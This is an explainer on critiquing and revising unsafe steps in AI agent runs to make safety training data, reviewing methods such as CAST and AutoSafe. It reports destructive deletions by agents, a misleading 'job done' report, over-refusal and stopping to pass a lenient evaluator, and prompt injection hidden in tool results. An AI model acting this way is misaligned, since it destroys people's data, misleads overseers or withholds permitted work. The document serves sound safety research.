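# Step-level critique and revision of agent trajectories to build safety training data

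## Agent trajectories and the idea of correcting one step

Step-level critique and revision turns runs in which AI agents acted unsafely into safety training data. A critic, usually a language model, reads the record of a run and marks the step where the agent went wrong. A reviser, which may be the same model, writes a safer step, and the developer trains the agent on the result. An earlier version of this method for chat models is Constitutional AI, published by Anthropic in 2022, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own replies using a written list of principles. A chat model can rewrite its whole reply, but the record of an agent's run also contains tool outputs, and everything after a bad step happened in an environment that the step had already changed.

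### What a run leaves behind

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. The tools are software functions that do things like search a folder or send a message. At a developer conference in 2025, Anthropic's Hannah Moran defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025).

A step is one turn of the loop. The model writes an action, often after some reasoning in plain language. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result as text, called the observation, which the model reads before it acts again. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) popularized this alternation of thought, action and observation. It also drew a distinction that matters for safety between thoughts, which change nothing outside the model, and actions, which can.

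A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. It begins with the instruction x, and at each step t the agent takes an action a_t and then receives an observation o_t. A trajectory of T steps is therefore x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2 and so on to a_T, o_T. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order and lets a_t include any reasoning the agent writes before it acts. The history h_t consists of the instruction and all actions and observations before step t. The agent chooses a_t using only h_t, but a critic who reads the finished record also sees what happened later.

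In an invented example, a user tells an agent to free space on a full 100 GB team drive and report to a colleague, Dana. The run takes five steps.

| Step | Action (a_t) | Observation (o_t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the folders | contracts-2024: 41 GB, unopened for 14 months |
| 2 | Read the quota | 96% full |
| 3 | Permanently delete contracts-2024 | "Deleted. Warning: legal hold overridden" |
| 4 | Read the quota | 55% full |
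| 5 | Tell Dana that the job is done | (end of run) |

A legal hold is an order to preserve records that a court case or an investigation may need. When the agent chose to delete the folder, its history h_3 contained the instruction, the folder list and the quota. The hold first appeared in o_3, after the agent had deleted the folder. According to Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) in *AgentBoundary*, agent safety differs from chat safety mainly because the facts that decide whether an action is permissible may surface only while the agent is working.

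Real agents have done much the same. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours and traces the deletion to a routine task that the agent misread.

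A trajectory can complete its task and still be unsafe. The drive run would pass many tests of success, because the quota fell by 41 points and Dana got a report. The gap between success and safety can be very wide. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a household simulator, where hazards include a burner left on after cooking. Before any safety training, the agent finished 66% of the tasks, but only 3% safely. Reading the last message does not help much in spotting unsafe runs either. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) points out that a harmless-looking reply can follow a tool call that has already done the harm, as happens in step 5.

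### What a developer can do with an unsafe run

The usual way to train on trajectories is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given target text in a given context. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the target tokens more probable. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats each turn of an agent's run as one training example, with the history h_t as the context and the recorded action a_t as the target. The training loss for a run is −Σ log π(a_t | h_t), summed over its steps, where π(a_t | h_t) is the probability the model gives to that action. The observations stay in the context, but the model isn't trained to produce them. The formula doesn't distinguish good actions from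 bad ones, so if a developer fine-tunes on the drive run as it stands, the model learns to delete contracts-2024 just as it learns to list the folders.

The simplest remedy is to discard the whole run. Developers of coding agents routinely do this with runs that fail their tests, and they lose a lot of data as a result. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) used a public set of about 25,000 coding trajectories, 61% of which had not solved the task. They reviewed 20 trajectories by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps in unsolved runs as mistakes, so the filter was discarding mostly sound work. It was also keeping some harmful steps. A critic model marked 4.1% of the steps in successful runs as harmful to the task, compared with 7.1% in unsuccessful ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the critic caught only 28% of the harmful steps that people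 had marked. For safety, keeping harmful steps is a bigger problem than discarding sound ones. For example, a filter that checks whether the drive has free space would keep the run that included the deletion.

A developer can instead keep the run and mask the bad step. Step 3 stays in the context so that step 4 still makes sense, but it is left out of the loss. Slinko and colleagues tried this on coding tasks. A model trained on every step of 5,000 solved and 5,000 unsolved runs resolved 28.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs. Training on the solved runs alone gave 30.9%, and training on both sets with the harmful steps of the unsolved runs masked gave 32.2%. The 1.3-point gain over solved runs alone is small but probably real (the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 2.3 points). But while masking stops the model from learning the deletion, it doesn't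 teach the model what to do instead. And unless the critic also catches step 5, the model still learns to tell Dana that all is well after a warning about a legal hold.

*Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fills part of that gap. The method masks the error and has a stronger model add a reflection and a corrected action directly after it, so the agent learns to recover. Recovery is enough when the agent clicks on the wrong color of bath brush in the paper's simulated shop, but it comes too late to undo a permanent deletion.

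Relabeling changes the training target at one step and leaves the rest of the record as it was. The developer keeps h_3, drops the deletion as a target, and asks a better model or a person what the agent should have done there. The idea comes from robotics and game playing. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, an algorithm that lets the learner act, records the situations it gets into, and collects an expert's action for each. The expert's action need not be executed. In the version that Li and colleagues built for language-model agents, the teacher labels every step, including those where the student's own action is executed.

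(The word has a second sense. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, relabels the instruction, so that a run that failed at one goal becomes a correct demonstration of another. That is a neat way to rescue a shopping trip that ended with the wrong purchase. It would do nothing for the team drive, where a new instruction to "delete contracts-2024" leaves the legal hold just as broken.)

Revision makes a new record in which a safer step replaces the unsafe one. Lee and colleagues return their simulator to the state just before the unsafe step, give the agent a short criticism, and have it act again from there. Yin and colleagues have the agent write a corrected version of the whole trajectory and then execute it from the start, where the benchmark allows that. Revision is not always easy to distinguish from relabeling. In *SafeAgent*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the history up to an unsafe action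 and let the agent reflect and try again until an evaluator passes the new action. They then train on the history and that one action, so the resulting example looks just like a relabeled one. It counts as revision because it was produced by criticizing the old step and checking the new one.

### Why keep the situation and change the step

A developer could avoid all this by having a strong, careful model do the same tasks and training the agent on its runs, but a careful model rarely gets into the situations where a less careful one goes wrong. The agent would learn how to behave in situations it may never reach, without guidance for the ones it does reach. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift, and its effect grows with the length of the run. Ross and colleagues show that a learner that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps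 of its own, because each mistake takes it further from the situations it was trained on. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that worst case is 25 mistakes, compared with an average of half a mistake if errors did not compound. Lauffer and colleagues report coding runs of up to 80 turns, so a 50-step run is realistic.

DAgger reduces the growth in error from T² to T, but only if the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. That assumption is reasonable for steering a car in a video game, one of the tasks Ross and colleagues tested. It is less reasonable for an agent that can delete things permanently, so the theorem offers less assurance about safety than about ordinary competence.

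The evidence from language-model agents mostly points the same way. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained three small models in two ways: on an expert's complete runs, and on the models' own runs with the expert's corrected actions in place of their mistakes. In WebShop, a simulated online store, training on the corrected runs led to success rates between 32% and 59%. Training on the expert's runs led to rates between 15% and 19%, which is worse than no training. But on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, the expert's runs worked better for all three models. In WebShop, the models trained on the expert's runs kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns, which may partly explain their low success rates. Both benchmarks measure whether the agent completes the task, so the results apply to safety only by analogy.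 The analogy is reasonable, because an agent that deletes folders because they are large and old needs practice in situations where it has found such a folder.

Revision also keeps the steps that came before the mistake. Steps 1 and 2 of the drive run are sound, and they took time and computation to produce. More importantly, they make step 3 tempting by establishing that the drive is nearly full and that one folder would solve the problem. *StepGuard (2026)*, which trains models to judge agents' steps, observes that unsafe executions in the real world are too rare to supply training data at scale. It therefore builds unsafe runs in a simulator and branches safe alternatives off the steps that precede the risky one. A developer who already has a real unsafe run has good reason to keep it. Yin and colleagues make this case for revision, treating failed runs as material to repair because training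 a model to copy them would teach it the failure.

### Four decisions

To turn the drive run into training data, someone has to decide which step is wrong. Step 3 did the damage, but the agent knew only the folder's size and when someone last opened it, so one could also fault it for not checking further before that step. Step 5 is also wrong, because the agent tells Dana that the job is done without mentioning the warning.

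Someone must also decide what should replace the flagged step. The agent could ask Dana, look for restrictions on the folder, move it to cheaper storage, pick another folder, or stop. Stopping protects the contracts but leaves the drive full, and agents already stop too readily in some settings. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 completed only 28.7% of tasks that looked risky but were fully authorized. The wording of the new step could also rely on information the agent didn't have at step 3, because whoever writes it has probably read the whole record, including the legal hold.

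If step 3 becomes a question to Dana, steps 4 and 5 no longer follow from it. The quota reads 55% because the original step 3 removed 41 GB. Without that removal, the drive is still 96% full, so the old reading and the old report are both false. The developer can cut steps 4 and 5, rewrite them, or, if a copy of the drive exists, run the agent again from the new step.

The revision also has to be checked. In the original run, the drive returned real results, but a replacement step that has only been written down has not been tested. It may call a tool the agent doesn't have, or prevent one harm and cause another. If the same model writes and grades the revision, it may miss the same problems both times.

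## Finding the step that should change

The critic's choice of which step to replace affects what the agent learns from the revision. Researchers may look for the first unsafe action, the decisive error or the safety-critical step. These are easy to confuse because they are the same step in a simple run, but they can be several steps apart in a longer one.

### Three targets

The first unsafe action is the earliest action that crosses a safety boundary. *DreamGuard* (2026), a system for stopping dangerous actions while an agent runs, defines it as the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazard if executed. An action that only looks sensitive doesn't count. Label reviewers can use later events, so the deletion at step 3 of the drive run qualifies even though the agent learned of the legal hold only after deleting. If they can't locate the boundary from the record, they leave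 the run out of the step-level tests.

The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have changed the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines it formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the trajectory after the mistaken action at step t is replaced with a correct one, with earlier steps kept and later steps adjusted. The decisive error is at the earliest step t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. The drive run completed its task, so it has no decisive error under this definition. For safety data, Z has to represent harm instead of task failure.

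Whether a step counts as decisive depends on how the later steps change once it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues adjust them "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that makes almost any early mistake decisive, because the later steps are corrected too. If the agent continues on its own instead, it may repeat the mistake. An agent that rechecks the quota at step 3 could still delete the folder at step 4, so correcting one step may only make harm less likely.

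Lee and colleagues define a safety-critical step as one where the agent can choose between a safe and an unsafe action, both actions would serve the task, and the choice determines whether the run is safe. Of the three definitions, only this one requires a safe action that serves the task, so a step doesn't qualify if the agent's only safe option is to give up.

In the drive run, all three targets fall on step 3. The deletion is the first harmful act, replacing it would have saved the contracts, and moving the folder to cheaper storage would have freed the same space. The targets no longer all fall on the same step in a variant where the drive has a trash folder and an archive with plenty of room, and the company keeps a register of legal holds.

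| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the folders | contracts-2024: 41 GB, unopened for 14 months |
| 2 | Search the register for "contracts-2042" | No holds found |
| 3 | Move contracts-2024 to the trash | "Moved. Legal hold applies. Trash empties at midnight." |
| 4 | Tell Dana that the job is done | (end of run) |

The decisive error is the mistyped search at step 2. It harms nobody, but a correctly spelled search would have revealed the hold. The first unsafe action is step 3, which puts the folder on course for deletion.

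The safety-critical step is harder to identify. The agent could have archived the folder at step 3, so that step technically meets the definition. But the register check had just returned no results, and nothing in the history gave the agent a reason to prefer archiving. At step 4 the warning is in the history, and the agent can still restore the folder and archive it. Lee and colleagues discard revisions that depend on facts the agent did not have, which favors step 4. Step 4 is also the most useful for safety training, because a revision there teaches the agent to act on a warning, while a revision at step 2 would mainly teach it to type more carefully.

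Some benchmarks avoid the choice by marking two points. *PASTABench* (2026) marks each of its 1,139 runs at the turn where a sign of risk first appears and at the turn where continuing would lead to irreversible harm. *AURA-Eval* (2026) marks the message from the user or the environment that introduces the risk and the step where the agent decides or acts.

Any critic could also use *AURA-Eval*'s rule that an action is not unsafe just because a better one was available. Without such a rule, a critic would have sound steps rewritten for being imperfect. But the labeling instructions are not entirely consistent, because they count an action as unsafe if it "fails to prevent" the risky outcome and also require that the agent affirmatively contributed to harm. Step 4 of the variant could therefore be labeled either safe or unsafe.

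Even a correctly identified mistake may not be the best place to intervene. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) took 1,864 runs from three benchmarks, tried four kinds of advice after every step but the last, and let the agent finish each time, producing about 82,000 continuations. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the first step that a judge considered wrong tended to fall in the last third of runs that advice could still rescue, but advice helped most in the middle. Advice also helped less after steps judged wrong than after steps judged correct.

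This may be partly because the advice came after the wrong step had been executed, whereas a revision replaces the step. But a one-step delay is unlikely to explain the distance between the middle of a run and its last third. The study measured task completion, so it doesn't show where a correction would prevent the most harm.

### How critics look for the step

The most dependable way to detect harm is a programmed rule. The household simulator that Lee and colleagues use comes with such rules. Some check an action before it runs, and others check the state of the house at the end. When the agent breaks a rule, GPT-4o reads the history, the current image and the rule, and finds the responsible step if the rule hasn't already identified it. On the team drive, a rule against deleting folders under legal hold would catch step 3 without any model's judgment. But someone has to think of the rule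 beforehand, and the drive has to expose which folders are under legal hold. A rule about the final state also leaves the model to do most of the search for the responsible step. If a tap is still running at the end, the fault could lie with any step after the agent last used it.

Other critics work without rules. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of having a model read the record. One of these, the step-by-step critic, reads the record one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to contain a mistake. Because it hasn't read the rest of the record, it can't blame the agent for something that only came out later. But a single false alarm ends the search. If the critic wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of each other, it has a 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, chance of getting past 19 sound steps to a mistake at step 20.

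The all-at-once critic reads the whole record and identifies the step that should change. It can connect the warning in o_3 with the deletion that caused it, but it has to find one step in a long text.

In binary search, the model predicts which half of the record contains the mistake, then does the same for that half until one step is left. A 29-step run takes at most five predictions. But the model can't go back after a wrong prediction, so if each one is right 90% of the time, it finds the step in about 59% of runs (0.9⁵).

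On the longer runs in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the step-by-step critic used about five times as many tokens as the all-at-once critic, and binary search used about twice as many.

A critic with tools can check facts that are missing from the record. Li, Duan and colleagues tested four kinds of advice, one of which comes from a critic that works in a copy of the environment restored to the step in question. The critic is prompted to stop pursuing the task and verify the work so far against the real state of the apps. It may take as many read-only steps as it needs. It then writes a critique, gives a verdict of correct or incorrect, and proposes a better next step if the verdict is incorrect.

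Such a critic could look up the hold before step 3 of the drive run, which makes it better at spotting danger than any critic that only reads the record up to that point. But what it finds can leak into the revision. The critic also needs a copy of the environment, which developers seldom have for an incident in a real company.

### CAST

*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang et al., 2026) builds a step-by-step critic and uses it to train an agent. The setting is τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations. The agent follows the company's written rules and uses tools to do things like cancel an order or change an address for a customer played by a model.

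They began by running a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, five times on each of 500 training tasks from an online shop, the Retail part of the benchmark. A group of models then judged every action in the 2,500 runs. One model retrieved the company rules that applied at that step, and another listed the tools that would fit. Further models made three separate checks:

- Hallucination: the action rests on an unsupported assumption or invented information, or it contradicts what the agent has seen.
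- Domain violation: the action breaks a rule of the company or a requirement of the task.
- Wrong tool: the agent chose a tool that doesn't suit the situation.

A coordinating model combined the answers into a written explanation e_t and a label y_t. The label is 1, for a valid action, only if none of the checks finds a fault:

y_t = 1[not hallucination and not domain violation and not wrong tool]

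With separate checks, a reviser knows what kind of fault to repair. At step 3 of the drive run, the first check might find that the agent had assumed an unopened folder was disposable. The second would find a fault only if the company's rules mentioned legal holds or required confirmation before deletion. The third might flag permanent deletion when cheaper storage was available. But rejecting an action whenever any check flags it also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of sound actions, independently of the others, the three together would reject about 14%.

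During this labeling, the models had access to privileged information such as the correct sequence of actions for the task, but the critic that Saeidi and colleagues then trained is given only the company's rules, the list of tools, the conversation so far and the proposed action. From these it has to produce both the explanation and the label. Its training loss is a weighted sum, λ_exp L_exp + λ_ver L_ver, where L_exp is the loss on the explanation and L_ver is the loss on the label. They trained one critic with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

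To produce training data for the agent, Saeidi and colleagues ran the 500 tasks again, five times each, with the trained critic checking each action before it ran. When the critic rejected an action, the 32-billion-parameter model revised it. The rejected action never ran, so there were no effects to undo and no later steps in the record to correct. They kept the runs that completed their task and fine-tuned smaller agents (the "policies") on the accepted actions, with the critic's comments in the context.

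The table gives the share of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter agents completed in a single run. Saeidi and colleagues trained these agents on Retail tasks only. "Successful runs only" refers to an agent fine-tuned on runs that completed the task without a critic.

| Domain | Base model | Successful runs only | CAST policy | CAST policy with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 7.2% | 27.6% | 26.1% | 28.3% |
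| Airline | 32.5% | 13.5% | 19.0% | 27.5% |
| Telecom | 25.0% | 31.2% | 26.4% | 29.2% |
| Telehealth | 22.5% | 30.0% | 33.8% | 28.8% |

On Retail, the CAST policy and the agent trained on successful runs without a critic both gained almost 19 points over the base model. The critic did make the policy more consistent. The CAST policy completed 16.5% of Retail tasks in all four runs, compared with 12.2% for the agent trained without a critic and 6.1% for the base model.

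On Airline, the policy's score fell from 32.5% to 19.0%. The agents having learned habits specific to Retail is a more likely cause than the critique, because training on successful Retail runs alone lowered the score even further, to 13.5%. Using the critic during the run recovered more than half of the loss. The 8-billion-parameter policy also rose on Retail, from 14.1% to 30.0%, and fell on Airline, from 13.5% to 9.5%. The Telecom and Telehealth results are less informative because those domains have only 18 and 20 tasks.

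Training made the critics much better at recognizing sound actions. Saeidi and colleagues compared their trained critics with GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that they only prompted. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 46.8% of all the actions it judged and correctly passed 24.0%, so it objected to about two thirds of the sound actions. The same calculation gives about 18% for the 4-billion-parameter critic and 15% for the larger one.

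These results are about following a shop's rules and completing a customer's request. The check for rule violations is the closest to a safety check, but an action can follow every written rule and still do harm. CAST also evaluates only the current action, and Saeidi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that it doesn't predict consequences.

### How often critics find the right step

Zhang and colleagues made an early measurement with Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The agents were answering questions that required work such as browsing the web and reading files, so the failures are wrong answers, not safety violations. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the decisive error in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion, so some of the labels are debatable.

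The critics rarely found the decisive step. On runs of up to ten steps, GPT-4o found it 13.5% of the time when it read the whole run at once, 15.3% when it went step by step and 16.6% when it used binary search. Random guessing would have found it 19.1% of the time. On longer runs from a hand-built system, the figures were 3.5%, 8.8% and 6.9%, with random guessing at 4.2%. Reasoning models also did badly on the longer runs, where OpenAI's o1 reached 13.8% and DeepSeek R1 6.9%, both going step by step. On runs of more than 90 steps, GPT-4o's accuracy was close to zero with all three methods.

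By late 2026 the best results on the same dataset were several times higher.

| Source | Critic and model | Short runs | Long runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Best of three designs, GPT-4o | 16.6% | 8.8% | – |
| Rafi and colleagues | FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 (short), DeepSeek V3.2 (long) | 46.0% | 29.1% | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | Direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | – |
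| Zheng and colleagues | Direct prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | – |
| Deng and colleagues | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | – | – | 52.7% |

Critics pick the wrong step partly because the consequences of an error are often easier to see than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang et al., 2026) calls this downstream contamination. In the paper's example, an agent clicks on the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its next steps are failed attempts to recover, which look worse than the click. In the drive run, a critic might flag the misleading report to Dana for the same reason.

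Two of the methods in the table try to trace the fault back to its source. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model work out how the task should have gone, without showing it the agent's intermediate steps, so that the agent's reasoning can't mislead the model. The method then labels how suspicious steps relate to each other, such as whether one builds on another's error, corrects it or introduces a new one. It keeps up to three candidate steps and checks whether fixing each one would have led to the expected answer.

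*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, a second agent compared it with another ranking at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count. The table was correct, but the second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*, so the method traced the error to step 16, as the human experts had.

Deng and colleagues also reran the three older designs on the 2026 models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and the critic's design made a large difference. Reading everything at once still found the exact step only 15% to 18% of the time, compared with 22% to 27% for step-by-step reading, 32% to 38% for binary search and 49% to 53% for their own method.

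It may matter less with the strongest models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic with a direct prompt. The models found the step in 43% to 52% of short runs and 25% to 39% of long ones. Judging from the percentages, the test included only 28 long runs, so one run changes a model's score by 3.6 points and the ranking of the models means little.

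Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations may contain more information about the error than their answers show. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probe found the erroneous step in 48% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right in 11% to 14%. Some of that gap may exist because only the probe was trained on labeled runs.

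With GLM-5.2, the all-at-once critic identified the exact step in 17.9% of runs and came within one step in 46.7%, so it was off by exactly one in more than a quarter of all runs. That is often close enough for debugging but not for revision, because the reviser would replace a sound step and leave the bad one in the record.

Deliberately inserted errors are much easier to find. On 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a later dataset built with such errors, the same all-at-once critic found 69.7% of them and DeFA found 80.3%. A critic tested on inserted errors is therefore likely to do worse on errors that an agent makes itself.

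The closest equivalent for safety is *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which collected 596 runs averaging 24 steps. Nobody attacks the agent in these runs, but in most of them it does something risky by itself, such as sending a payment without confirming the recipient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 out of 100 at telling risky runs from safe ones. When it had to find the risky steps and say which of five kinds of failure each one was, its score fell to 45.9, even though a location within three steps of the right one counted as correct. With twelve finer categories, it fell to 36.1. The two lower scores understate how often the model found the right place because they also require the right diagnosis. But most of the risks were planted, which probably made them easier to find.

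### Labeling a single step as unsafe

A critic can also judge one action at a time, without saying which action in the run mattered most. This task is easier, and the scores are higher. *StepGuard* reports results for a 4-billion-parameter model that reads the history and a proposed action, then labels the action safe or unsafe. Averaged over two test sets, its labels were right 84.8% of the time, and its F1 score was 84.1. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe actions the model catches.) GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, scored 81.3% and 83.3.

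The average combines very different results on the two sets. StepGuard was right 95.7% of the time on TS-Bench-Dojo, where the danger comes from instructions that an attacker has hidden in tool results, but only 73.8% of the time on TS-Bench-Harm, where the user asks for something harmful. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful requests to the training data raised its accuracy on TS-Bench-Harm by 8.3 points, so the weakness seems to come partly from the training data. The drive run fits neither set well, since nobody in it means any harm.

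The researchers also checked 100 runs from an outside dataset by hand. StepGuard correctly classified 88% of the unsafe runs and 76% of the safe ones, though it was classifying whole runs rather than single steps.

Accuracy alone can be a poor guide when choosing a critic, because guard models differ greatly in the kind of mistake they make. AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B recognized 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones, while an untuned Qwen3-4B recognized 22.2% of unsafe examples and 98.9% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard, a chat moderation model, classified 71.1% of the actions in TS-Bench-Dojo correctly but caught none of the unsafe ones, so its F1 score was zero.

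## Writing the replacement step

After the critic flags a step, the reviser writes the step the agent should have taken. The new step has to be safe, still serve the task, and use only what the agent knew at the time. It also has to suit the agent that will learn to reproduce it.

### What the reviser can change

The reviser can change the agent's reasoning, its choice of tool, the tool's arguments, or a message to the user. Suppose the agent had written, "Nobody has opened contracts-2024 for 14 months, so it is safe to delete," before the deletion at step 3 of the drive run. The reviser could correct that assumption, replace the deletion tool with one that archives folders, or keep the deletion tool but change its target to a folder of temporary files. At step 5, it could add the missing warning to the message to Dana.

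A small edit keeps more of the agent's own plan, but the parts of the edited step must still agree. Changing only the message can leave the harm in place. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* that a model may refuse in its text and still issue the unsafe tool call.

Changing only the tool call causes a subtler problem. Suppose the reviser keeps the sentence about the folder being safe to delete, but follows it with a question to Dana. If r_t is the reasoning and c_t is the tool call or message that follows it, the training loss for the step is:

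−log π(a_t | h_t) = −log π(r_t | h_t) − log π(c_t | h_t, r_t)

Training on this step makes the unsafe reasoning more likely. It also teaches the agent to ask a question just after concluding that it doesn't need to. Masking the reasoning would stop the agent from learning to write it, but the agent would still learn to act against it. An agent that learns to ignore its own reasoning is harder to predict, and its reasoning is less useful for monitoring.

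*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), a study of coding agents' trajectories, warns that a single mismatch between thought and action can make a run fail or cost more. A reviser can avoid adding new ones by rewriting the reasoning first and then generating the action from it.

### Who writes the new step

The critic is an obvious choice to write the new step, because it has already identified the error and can return the diagnosis and the new step together. But a critic that has read the whole run may include facts from later in the run, such as the legal hold. It may also write in a style the agent would never use.

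A stronger model may find a better solution than the agent could. In CAST, for example, a large model revises the actions that smaller agents then learn. But the new step may differ a lot from the agent's own writing.

The agent can also write the replacement step itself after reading the criticism k, by sampling a new step a′ from π(· | h_t, k). The developer then trains the agent to produce a′ from the history h_t alone, using the loss −log π(a′ | h_t). This technique, known as context distillation, teaches the agent to take the improved step without being shown the criticism.

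When the agent's own model writes the replacement step, with the criticism as the only new input, the step stays close to what the agent would normally produce. Most of its words are already fairly probable without the criticism, so training mainly affects the words that express the new decision. When another model writes the step, some of the training goes into copying that model's phrasing, which the agent may learn without the judgment behind it.

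Self-revision works only if the agent can see the problem once someone raises it, which it often can. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o acts as a home assistant and obeys an instruction to set the thermostat in a baby's room to 0°C. When they ask the model to judge the same action, it calls the action unsafe because of the risk of hypothermia. If an agent can't find a safe action even with the criticism, a stronger model has to write one.

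The developer deletes the criticism from the training context because the deployed agent will usually run without a critic. An agent trained with the criticism in view might learn to look for restrictions only when criticism prompts it to. CAST instead keeps the criticism in the context, which makes sense because its critic can also run alongside the trained agent. Other methods keep the criticism as a training target, so that the agent learns to write it.

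Deleting the criticism doesn't remove the information the agent took from it. If the critic writes that contracts-2024 is under a legal hold, the agent may repeat this in its new reasoning, and the training example will show the agent citing a fact that appears nowhere in h_3. A phrase like "as you pointed out" causes a milder version of the same problem. It is safer for the critic to write that the agent hasn't checked whether the company must keep the contracts, or to cite a general principle from a written constitution.

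### AutoSafe

Zhou and colleagues automated self-revision in AutoSafe, which they released in May 2025. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes a user instruction for a given set of tools and a type of harm, such as data loss. Some instructions are ordinary, some are vague and some are malicious.
2. The agent proposes an action, and an evaluator judges whether it is safe. The evaluator is also GPT-4o, and its prompt describes the risks of the task.
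3. If the action is safe, GPT-4o makes up a realistic result for the tool and the agent continues, for up to 15 steps. In an adversarial version, the simulator also knows the risk and makes up results that tempt the agent into it.
4. When the evaluator finds an unsafe action, AutoSafe stores the instruction and the history before that action.
5. The agent acts again from the stored situation. If the evaluator calls the new action unsafe, a model called the reflector explains why in a few sentences and suggests an improvement, and the agent retries. This continues until an action passes or the agent reaches the limit of ten attempts.
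6. AutoSafe saves the stored situation and the safe action as a training example, without the reflection.

(The published pseudocode has the test in step 5 the wrong way round, so it saves the actions that the evaluator calls unsafe. The text describes the procedure as above.)

In the team drive example, AutoSafe would store the instruction, the folder list and the quota, then have the agent retry its next action until the evaluator accepted it. The deletion would never run. This situation has two steps before the unsafe action, so it would be about as short as most of the stored situations, which average 2.63 steps.

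Zhou and colleagues used 500 generated instructions to build a dataset of more than 600 risky situations with safe actions, at about 10 cents per situation. They fine-tuned four open models on the data and tested them on 50 situations derived from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. In the table, "safe" is the share of situations in which the agent's next action was safe, and "useful" is the share of complete runs that people judged to have met the user's request.

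| Agent | Safe, before training | Safe, after training | Useful, before training | Useful, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 58% | 40% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 64% | 78% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 74% | 44% | 76% |
| GLM-4 9B | 36% | 78% | 52% | 80% |

Training worked better than having untrained agents reflect before each action. Reflection brought the two Llama models to 44% and 46%, left GLM-4 at 36% and lowered Qwen2.5 to 26%. In 32 risky cases that annotators had collected by running terminal commands on real systems, the trained agents acted safely 59% to 72% of the time, compared with 28% to 47% before training.

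These are large gains, but AutoSafe uses the same evaluator to choose the training actions and to score the tests. If the evaluator is too lenient toward some kind of action, the agents learn that action and then get credit for it on the tests. The evaluator is lenient toward stopping, since it is prompted to treat ending the run, or going back to the user for more information, as usually posing no immediate risk. An agent that can't find a safe way to continue can therefore pass by stopping.

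The trained agents seem to have learned some of this. The paper shows five actions by the trained 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One asks the user a question, and one checks for files with the same name before moving anything. In the other three, the agent mentions confirming something with the user in its reasoning but then ends the run with an empty answer, so the user never gets a question. This happens partly because the agent's prompt has it end the run whenever it needs more information, but a reviser should still avoid this kind of mismatch between reasoning and action.

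The high usefulness scores are weak evidence of how often the agents stop when they could safely continue. Each generated task comes with an expected outcome, which is sometimes to ask the user, and an agent that stops to ask in such a task can count as useful. For example, one user wants to delete three notes called "financialReport", the agent finds more than three, and the expected outcome is that it confirms which ones to delete.

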